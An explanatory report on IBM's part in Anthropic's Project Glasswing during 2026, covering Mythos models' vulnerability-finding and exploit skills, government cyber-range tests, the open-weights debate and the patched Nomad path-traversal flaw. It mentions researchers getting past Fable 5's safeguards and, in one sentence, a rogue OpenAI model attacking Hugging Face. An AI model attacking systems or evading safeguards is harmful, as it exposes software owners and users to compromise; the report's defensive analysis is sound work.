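# IBM in Project Glasswing: AI-assisted software security from April to December 2026

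## Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview and IBM's stake in them

On 19 May 2026 IBM announced that it was a member of Project Glasswing, a programme in which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations a restricted AI model for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. IBM said it had been hardening its own products and contributing fixes to open-source projects as part of that work.

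Glasswing began with one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. Security depends in large part on whether defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers find and exploit them.

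### How a flaw gets found and repaired

Most vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes, and some sit in the code for decades. A flaw that the developers do not know about is called a zero-day. No fix exists for it, so an attacker who finds it first can use it until someone else notices. OpenBSD, an operating system that many organisations choose for firewalls because of its reputation for security, had contained one such flaw since 1998, according to Security Management's *Project Glasswing*. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it.

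Triage follows discovery and means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is and what to fix first. Security teams usually express severity as a CVSS score, which a standard formula sets between 0 and 10. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, the company's staff or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and then writes a detailed report for the maintainers, the people responsible for the affected open-source project. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had also been receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, which took nearly as long to reject as good ones took to confirm. While a valid report waits for review, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it.

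The report to the maintainers is private. Under the convention of coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the details only after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability) if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to update, but it protects them only if nobody else finds the same flaw in the meantime. Someone else is more likely to find it as more people get tools that can search the same code.

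Writing the patch takes time as well. Developers have to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking anything else, and often write a backport, a version of the fix for an older release that customers still run. Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws found with the Preview took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports because they needed more time. When an open-source project publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the new code with the old and work out what was wrong, sometimes before users know there is a patch to install.

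Users normally learn of a flaw through an advisory, a public notice naming the affected versions, and a CVE, a public identifier for the flaw. For example, the Preview found CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake banking site that looked genuine. Advisories are as useful to attackers as to users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers found Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

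Users usually take longer than those 31 minutes to install a patch, because companies test updates before they trust them and some systems are hard to stop. The wait grows when the flaw is in a dependency, a package that another program needs to run. The original open-source project has to fix the flaw first. A vendor then has to build the fix into its own product and ship an update before its customers can begin testing. IBM is in this position with many thousands of packages.

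### The launch on 7 April 2026

Anthropic presented Glasswing as a way to give defenders a head start before models with similar skills reached people who would misuse them. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), and three make chips or network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom). The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. IBM was not on the list. Anthropic had also given Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which the announcement did not name.

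Members could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to use it for tasks like searching source code, testing compiled programs without seeing the source, and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weak points. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short fragment of text). A much smaller sum, $4 million in cash, went to organizations that support the open-source developers who would have to fix the flaws. Of this, $2.5 million went to the security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

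Anthropic justified withholding the model by citing the thousands of zero-days its staff had found with it over a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. In its May report, it said that no AI company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. At launch, it had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

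### What tests of the Preview found

Anthropic's examples are striking, but the company selected them itself. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, they include a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities together to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Chaining matters for triage because a flaw that looks harmless on its own may be part of a serious attack.

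Outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In April it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of exercise it covers is "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

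AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, are harder. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

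AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

The ranges are easier to attack than real networks in that they have no defenders watching, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges also test how well a model attacks networks, whereas Glasswing members mostly needed a tool to find mistakes in their code.

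The best evidence for that comes from the members. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, since the organisation and product were the same and the versions were only two releases apart. However, Anthropic did not say how much effort went into each search, and a larger search will find more with any model.

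Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for a large number of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These figures show that the model was useful, but without an earlier figure for comparison, they don't show how much better it was than its predecessors. Cloudflare's team also judged its rate of false positives, or reports of flaws that turn out not to exist, to be better than that of human testers. This may be more telling, because every false positive takes time to triage.

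### Whether other models do as well

On 8 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer and veteran security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He argued that reporters had repeated Anthropic's claims so uncritically that people now took it for common knowledge that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, "which is just not true". He also thought there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's figures, since so few of the reported flaws had patches, and he objected that the company was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic defends withholding them by citing the disclosure convention, under which details stay private until a patch is in wide use because publishing them earlier would endanger users. That is a fair reason, but outsiders still cannot check the numbers.

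Schneier offered no test results in support of his main claim, though some existed. Within a month of Glasswing's launch, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", and it completed the attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for the Preview. Both models averaged around 22 of the 32 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 did better than the Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. On these results, Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months looked badly wrong.

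Three days after Schneier's post, the research group Epoch AI pointed out a problem with the comparison. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find and noted that two versions of the Preview were in circulation. Some of the early tests had used an internal checkpoint that was indeed very close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing members received a newer, stronger one. In AISI's later results, the newer checkpoint succeeded on "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, and only the Preview had ever completed "Cooling Tower". With only ten attempts per model, the difference on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck.

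Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered the Preview's lead in exploit development clear. Much of that lead came from newer tests that are still hard enough to separate the best models. One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit that works with the standard protections switched on.

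But Schneier was talking about finding flaws, which a test that begins by describing the flaw doesn't measure. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to tell the leading models apart. The remaining evidence is indirect and mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could equally be due to a better model or to the $100 million in credits, which paid for a lot of searching that nobody had done before.

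Two cases support Schneier. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large body of code, which weakens this evidence. The case of curl, a library for transferring data, is stronger. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. The Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

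Schneier therefore went too far in calling the common belief "not true", since no one could have established that in June 2026, but he was right that the evidence did not support it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the Preview's advantage was that it produced fewer false positives and better judged which flaws were serious. This fits with the model's skill at exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. It would also be a considerable advantage in practice, because Anthropic reported in May that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

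### The models that followed

Anthropic had replaced the Preview three times by December 2026. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June the company released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners who already had access to the Preview, and Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has checked.

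The scores in the table are success rates on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack tasks developed by the security company Irregular. Epoch AI collected the first two scores and Anthropic published the others.

| Model | Released | Who could use it directly | CyScenarioBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Glasswing members | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Vetted partners, with an interruption from 12 June | 36.7% |
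| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By early October 2026 | Vetted organisations | 61.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | 76.3% |

Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, Cyber Security News reported. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The suspension came within days of the model's release and showed that a government order could cut off any company that had built its search for flaws around the model.

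Access has since widened in two ways. In August Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 indirectly, through its code-scanning product Claude Security, to customers on its Enterprise plans. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model freely. Someone who receives only findings and suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit.

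Direct access came in October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access. Existing Glasswing members, whose numbers had grown since April, were to move into the tier named Specialized Access. On 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector gained access to Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud for government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

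Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third as much as the Preview, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. The skills are no longer limited to the Mythos models. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards switched off, more than Mythos 5.1. In April Anthropic had kept the capability from attackers by withholding the model from the public, but by the autumn it was relying largely on safeguards inside models that anyone could buy.

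### What IBM has to protect

In October 2025, before Glasswing began, IBM announced a partnership to build Anthropic's Claude models into IBM's software products. IBM is therefore a customer and business partner of the company whose programme it praised in May 2026, as well as a user with a lot of software to defend.

The oldest part of that software runs on mainframes, the large computers on which banks and other institutions process transactions. IBM says its mainframes handle global financial transactions, and it has clients in more than 175 countries. Mainframe customers tend to be careful about updates, with good reason, so the last stage in the life of a vulnerability is likely to be long for them.

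Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, sells tested and supported versions of open-source software. Its main products are built on the Linux operating system and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. When the Preview finds a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the kernel's developers fix them first, and Red Hat then has to add the fixes to each release that its customers still run.

IBM also owns HashiCorp, which it bought for $6.4 billion in February 2025, a purchase noted in *Anthropic partners with IBM to embed Claude AI in enterprise software*. HashiCorp makes tools for running cloud systems, including Terraform, which sets up the servers and networks that engineers describe in a file. A flaw in such a tool can be serious because the tool often holds the credentials for everything it manages. IBM is the original developer here, so outside researchers send it their reports, and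 it has to triage them and write the patches itself.

IBM's largest exposure is to code written by others. The company said in late May 2026 that it used more than 62,000 open-source packages and had deep expertise in over 10,000 of them, or about one in six. That smaller group includes Kafka and Cassandra, which handle large amounts of data, and Ansible, which automates the configuration of computers. For most of the remaining 50,000 or so, IBM presumably depends on the packages' maintainers, including volunteers like those who were asking Anthropic to slow down, to confirm flaws and write fixes.

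## April 2026: IBM argues that powerful AI should be open

On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, IBM's head of software, Rob Thomas (2026), in *Open Source, After Mythos*, argued that AI this powerful should be open to wide scrutiny. He accepted that Claude Mythos Preview's skills were striking and its risks real, but he did not think secrecy was the way to manage them. His argument runs as follows:

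1. AI is changing from a product into infrastructure, something that other systems, institutions and markets depend on.
2. Infrastructure is safer when many people can examine it, because no single company can foresee every failure or every misuse. His evidence is open-source software.
3. Therefore a few companies should not be the only ones who understand the most capable models, and AI that becomes infrastructure should be open.

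Thomas did not define openness. Applied to AI, the word usually refers to open weights, which means that the developer publishes the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A much weaker kind of openness is to keep the weights private but let outsiders test the model. Thomas did not ask Anthropic to publish the Preview's weights, and he called restricting access "an understandable instinct". But open weights are the closest counterpart to open-source software, and IBM signed a letter defending them in July.

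The claim that AI is becoming infrastructure is plausible, and events in June supported it. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide, and Fable 5 returned only on 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. However, a single model is easier to replace than an operating system. Anthropic released an upgrade to the Preview after about two months, and IBM called its approach to security "multi-model" in *Putting frontier AI to work to strengthen defenses*. A company that can switch between models depends less on any one of them, but it still depends on the few developers that make the best ones.

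### The record of open-source security

The flaws that Anthropic publicised at the launch are a problem for Thomas's argument. The faulty OpenBSD code was public for 27 years before the Preview found the mistake, and the faulty FFmpeg code was public for 16. If public code were safe because many people examine it, someone should have found these flaws long before an AI model did.

However, Thomas claimed only that security improves "more often" through scrutiny than through concealment, so a few old flaws do not refute him. The Preview also found vulnerabilities in every major operating system, including closed ones such as Windows. Counting flaws would not show whether open or closed software is more secure, because researchers find more flaws in code they can read.

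Curl is better evidence for his argument, since the Preview found only one minor flaw in that heavily audited library. Scrutiny does seem to work when someone examines the code, but publishing code only makes that possible. Even IBM has deep expertise in only about one in six of the open-source packages it uses.

Thomas allowed for this when he credited open foundations "combined with serious governance, active maintenance, and broad scrutiny". That version of the premise is easier to defend, but much of the credit then goes to skilled labour, which a company could equally well pay for on closed code. Openness adds the freedom for outsiders to inspect code without permission, so Anthropic could search OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and anyone can now check the repairs.

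### Examining a model

Even if open code is safer, open AI models may not be. A programmer can find the faulty line in source code and change it, and everyone who installs the patch gets the fix. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and no line in it is an instruction to refuse requests for exploits. Anthropic has full access to Claude's weights and still needs research to work out what the model is doing. In one study, its researchers trained Claude to translate its internal states into text because, as Anthropic put it, such models "talk in words but think in numbers".

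Open weights mostly give outsiders the freedom to experiment. They can run as many tests as their budgets allow, study the model's internal workings and retrain it to see how easily they can remove its safeguards. Thomas's worry about concentrated understanding has some merit here, because outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's figures on the Preview, as Schneier complained.

They can still learn a good deal without the weights. In June, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify vulnerabilities. Their report prompted the export controls, according to Poireault. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests, and said the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. It also made Fable 5 block more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also set up a programme for security researchers to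 report further weaknesses.

In this case, outsiders scrutinized a closed model, and their work led to a fix within weeks. Anthropic could fix the model for every user at once because it controlled all access to it. If the weights had been public, anyone who wanted to exploit the weakness could have kept using the old version.

### Attackers and defenders

A more serious problem with the comparison to open source is that publishing a model that finds vulnerabilities exposes other people's software to attack. When OpenBSD's developers publish their code, attackers and defenders can both study it, and each flaw the developers fix is one fewer for attackers to use. Outsiders who examine a published model may improve it, but that doesn't patch the systems it can be used to attack.

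On 24 July, IBM and 24 others argued for open models in a signed open letter aimed at US policymakers, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because attackers can breach these models, and the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

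Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and one of the signatories, provided their best example that same week. It said it had used an open Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Anthropic lifts some of its restrictions for security teams it has verified, but that is little help to a company that first runs into the restrictions during an attack.

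The argument against openness is mainly about time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that attackers need only one weakness and can reuse an exploit indefinitely, while defenders have to cover everything. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Mark Hughes, who runs IBM's cybersecurity services, told the company's news site in May that the average time to exploit a published vulnerability had fallen from 23 days to nine hours in a year. A bank that takes weeks to test a mainframe update gains little from having the same model as the attacker.

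Equal access therefore probably favours attackers while finding flaws is much faster than fixing them. It could favour defenders later, once developers routinely use such models to catch mistakes before they ship code.

### Anthropic's case for restricted access

Anthropic based its case on this gap. In its May report, it described an interim period in which people find vulnerabilities quickly but patch them slowly, and Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start during that period. Anthropic warned that no company yet had adequate safeguards against misuse, and that if another developer released a similar model without them, almost anyone in the world would soon be able to exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily.

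If that was right, nobody could have opened the Preview to public scrutiny without also giving it to criminals. Publishing a model's weights too early is also harder to correct than restricting them for too long, because the developer cannot take them back. Thomas did not answer this argument. He wrote that restricting access "can look like caution", but he did not estimate the harm a release might do or propose a safeguard that would still work on a model anyone can modify.

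The case was strongest in April and has weakened since. On 9 June, 18 days after saying that no company had adequate safeguards, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the new safeguards conservatively, so that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Amazon's researchers got past them within days. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or Anthropic had lowered its standard, and the second is hard to rule out.

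Restricting one company's models also doesn't limit access to other companies' models. In July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic had said all along that others would catch up, and it claimed only to be giving defenders time. How much that time helped depends on how many flaws they fixed.

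Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the open letter on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

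Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The letter's signatories preferred protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can withdraw its product, but it is a poor rule for published weights, which nobody can recall. Neither Thomas nor the signatories named a level of capability at which a developer should keep weights private. Mishcon de Reya noted that a rich AI company can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's answer was to exempt less capable models.

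### Whether IBM contradicted itself

Forty days after Thomas's essay, IBM announced that it was a member of Glasswing. It did not say when it had joined, so it may already have had access to the Preview when he wrote the essay.

IBM arguably did what Thomas had warned against. He had written that opacity could no longer be "the organizing principle for safety" once AI became critical infrastructure. IBM then became one of roughly 50 partners with access to a model that almost nobody else could examine. In the May announcement, Thomas praised the collaboration for making "the entire ecosystem stronger" but did not mention opening the model.

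The announcement presented IBM's part in Glasswing as reflecting its "long-held view that openness and scrutiny are prerequisites for security at scale". By this IBM meant reporting flaws through coordinated disclosure, sending patches to open-source projects and sharing good practice with other members. In April Thomas had gone further and applied that view to "the models themselves".

On the other reading, there is no contradiction, because Thomas was arguing about how the industry should develop, and a company can want different rules while working under the present ones. He never suggested that anyone should boycott restricted models. If IBM had refused to join, the Preview would have been no more open, and IBM's customers might have been left with flaws that the company could have found. Patches that IBM sends to open-source projects are public, so people without access to the model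 also get some of the benefit.

Four of Glasswing's eleven launch partners (CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia) also signed the July letter, and Google signed later. They evidently saw no conflict between using a restricted model and defending open ones.

IBM's decision to join is easy to defend on these grounds, but the wording of its announcement is harder to defend. IBM claimed to be following its old principle while leaving out the part that Glasswing doesn't satisfy.

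### Commercial interests and later statements

IBM stood to gain from the position that Thomas took. He argued that open systems "do not destroy value. They move it", and that it moves towards things such as implementation, reliability and trust, which are largely what IBM sells. This reasoning was familiar long before AI models. RedMonk (2006), an analyst firm, passed on a reader's list of IBM's possible motives for using open source, which included undermining Microsoft, bringing in services work and leading customers towards more expensive products. A good open model would similarly weaken the companies that sell access to closed ones, and many businesses would pay for help running it.

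Restricted models also help IBM's business. The company builds Claude into its own software, and its paid open-source programme, Lightwell, draws on lessons from Glasswing and OpenAI's restricted programme for security work, StorageReview reported.

Anthropic has an obvious interest on the other side. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, have said that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) points out that none of the letter's original signatories sold a closed frontier model. But OpenAI and Google, which do sell such models, signed later, so commercial interest cannot fully explain support for the letter.

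IBM also publishes some of its own models, including one for studying the Moon that it released with NASA in September (IBM, 2026). This is consistent with the essay but is a weak test of its argument, because a lunar model wouldn't help a hacker.

By November IBM was arguing for open models largely on grounds of cost and control. In *IBM CEO*, an article for Fortune, IBM's chief executive Arvind Krishna (2026) described a test in which AI models designed hardware for correcting errors in quantum computers. An open-weight model achieved a 52-fold speedup in the design for $26, while a leading closed model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299.

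*Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* reports that Krishna has said elsewhere that open models cost 10% to 25% as much per token as the leading closed ones and perform nearly as well. His example fits the claim about cost much better than the claim about performance, since the open model achieved only about a quarter of the speedup. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) reported that he also predicted open-weight models might account for four-fifths of the tokens that AI systems process in three to five years.

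In the Fortune article, Krishna advised companies to use a cheap open model to explore hundreds of early chip designs and pay for a closed model to finish the chip, rather than move everything to open models. This position is more modest than Thomas's "design requirement", and it is consistent with using a restricted model to look for flaws in IBM's own products.

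## 12 May 2026: a flaw found with Claude is fixed in IBM's Nomad

On 12 May 2026, IBM published fixes for CVE-2026-7474, a serious flaw in Nomad, one of the products it had acquired with HashiCorp. An outside security researcher had reported the flaw in collaboration with Claude. IBM announced its membership of Project Glasswing a week after the fixes. Public records cover most of the flaw's history.

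### How the flaw worked

Nomad is a workload scheduler. A company with many servers tells Nomad which programs to run and how much memory and processing power each one needs. Nomad picks a machine for each program, starts the program there and restarts it if it fails. Every machine in the group, or cluster, runs a Nomad agent, a background program that carries out these instructions.

Some programs need storage that survives a restart. Nomad's dynamic host volumes let users create such storage on a machine in the cluster if an administrator has authorised them. A plugin, a small separate program, sets up the storage. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-15* (2026), users can choose Nomad's built-in plugin, "mkdir", or one that an administrator has placed in the plugin folder.

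The user's request names a machine and a plugin, and Nomad runs the plugin with that name. In the affected versions, the name could lead out of the plugin folder, a flaw known as path traversal. A file path can go up to a parent folder as well as down into a subfolder, so software that adds a user's text to a folder's path without checking the result may open a file elsewhere on the disk. A user could therefore make Nomad run a program that was not a plugin by crafting the plugin name.

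Nomad runs plugins under the same account as its agent, which HashiCorp said was "likely root", the account with unrestricted control of a Linux machine. To exploit the flaw, a user needed permission to create host volumes and read information about the cluster's machines. An administrator might reasonably give both permissions to a developer who should not have root access. That developer, or anyone who stole the developer's password, could then run programs as root.

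### Who could get the fix

The flaw affected every version from 1.10.0 until the fix. According to IBM's *Nomad vulnerable to path traversal in dynamic host volume* (2026), users of the free Community Edition should upgrade to version 2.0.1. Customers of the paid Enterprise edition could also choose one of two backports, 1.11.5 or 1.10.11. Community users on version 1.10 or 1.11 therefore had to move to a new major version to get the fix, which usually takes more testing than a small update.

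IBM also gave Enterprise customers a workaround in case they could not upgrade. They could add a short rule in Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, that rejects any request for a volume unless it specifies the mkdir plugin. The rule blocks the attack, but it also blocks every plugin that the customer's administrators have added, so a company that depends on one of those plugins would have had to stop creating volumes with it until it upgraded. IBM offered Community users no workaround, although their administrators could presumably withdraw the permission to create host volumes.

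### The timeline

The dates come from several public records. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, reproduces the full CVE record. Anthropic's own entry for the flaw, *ANT-2026-CN7KX43N · nomad* (2026), no longer shows the original date, but Vulners, a database that gathers records from many sources, lists it as 12 April. The date of the corrected code comes from a version number in Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation*.

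| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 April | Original date of Anthropic's record |
| 29 April | HashiCorp reserves the CVE number |
| 7 May | Anthropic commits to a digital fingerprint of its report |
| 11 May | Timestamp of the corrected code |
| 12 May | HashiCorp and IBM publish their bulletins, naming the fixed versions |
| 20 May | Anthropic reveals its entry |
| 19 August | Anthropic withdraws its entry |

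The first date, 12 April, is most likely when Anthropic entered the flaw in its own list, and probably not when HashiCorp learned of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its entries now carry a date labelled "Discovered or logged" instead of one labelled "Reported to tracker". HashiCorp presumably had the report by 29 April, when it reserved the number.

On that reading, the process took 30 days, and HashiCorp needed at least 13 of them to prepare the fix. That minimum is close to the two-week average Anthropic gave for serious flaws found with the Preview, and the full 30 days are well within the 90 that coordinated disclosure allows.

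According to its timestamp, a developer corrected the code about 28 hours before the CVE record became public. HashiCorp may have kept the change private until the release. If it put the code online straight away, an attacker watching for changes had about a day to study it before customers received a warning.

### How the score comes to 8.8

HashiCorp gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, which is high. It chose and published the eight settings that determine the score. The standard assigns a number to each setting except scope, which determines which version of the formula applies.

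| Input | Setting | Meaning in this case | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker can work remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Low | The attacker needs an account, but not an administrator's | 0.62 |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to click on or approve anything | 0.85 |
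| Scope | Unchanged | The damage stays within what the flawed software already controls | None |
| Confidentiality | High | The attacker can read protected data | 0.56 |
| Integrity | High | The attacker can change data or programs | 0.56 |
| Availability | High | The attacker can shut the system down | 0.56 |

The first four numbers measure how easy the attack is. Multiplying them together, and then by a constant of 8.22, gives the exploitability score:

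8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The last three measure the damage. The formula combines them in the way one combines independent probabilities, so that the total approaches 1 but never passes it, and multiplies the result by 6.42:

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The two parts add up to about 8.71. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which makes 8.8.

If HashiCorp had marked the scope as changed, the same formula would have given a score of 9.9, which counts as critical. One could argue for that, because a flaw in a scheduler can give an attacker control of the whole machine. However, the Nomad agent usually runs as root already, so the machine arguably falls within what Nomad controls. The US National Vulnerability Database has deferred its own analysis and lists only HashiCorp's score.

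CVSS also does not measure how likely an attack is. On 12 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. In late September, a statistical forecast displayed by GCVE put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.7%, near the middle of the range for all known vulnerabilities. This is reassuring, but a company that had let many people create volumes still had good reason to install the fix quickly.

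### Who found it

HashiCorp credited the report to "Adrian Denkiewicz at Doyensec in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Doyensec is a security firm. Anthropic normally has one of six outside firms triage the possible flaws Claude finds and report the real ones (Anthropic, 2026). The credit's wording appears to be standard, since CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security incident response centre, lists credits with the same wording for other reviewers.

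Claude therefore probably found the flaw in Nomad's public source code, and Denkiewicz confirmed it. The records don't specify who did what or which Claude model was used. The South Korean security company AhnLab included Nomad in its *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*, but the case is weaker evidence about the Preview than that title suggests, because Anthropic's search of open-source code used several Claude models, including an early snapshot of the Preview.

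It does show that a search with Claude found a real, high-severity flaw in an IBM product and that IBM's developers fixed it. As of November, Anthropic still knew of no patch for about seven in eight of the flaws it had disclosed.

The case doesn't show what IBM itself found with the model, and it doesn't support IBM's claim a week later that it had been hardening its own products as a Glasswing member. The CVE record classes the discovery as external, and Anthropic could have searched Nomad's public code even if IBM had never joined. IBM and HashiCorp responded as any vendor would to an outside report.

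### Why Anthropic's entry disappeared

On 19 August Anthropic withdrew its entry for the flaw and gave no reason. In its explanation of the dashboard, Anthropic says it withdraws an entry when, for example, it has retracted the finding, the finding duplicates a known issue, or someone has edited the details and created a new entry. An edited entry should have reappeared under the same CVE number, but that number was missing from Anthropic's public list on 2 November, so a retraction or a duplicate seems more likely.

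If Claude's finding was a duplicate, someone else may have found the flaw first, and the case would be less impressive. The flaw is not in doubt, because HashiCorp fixed it and the CVE record is still valid.

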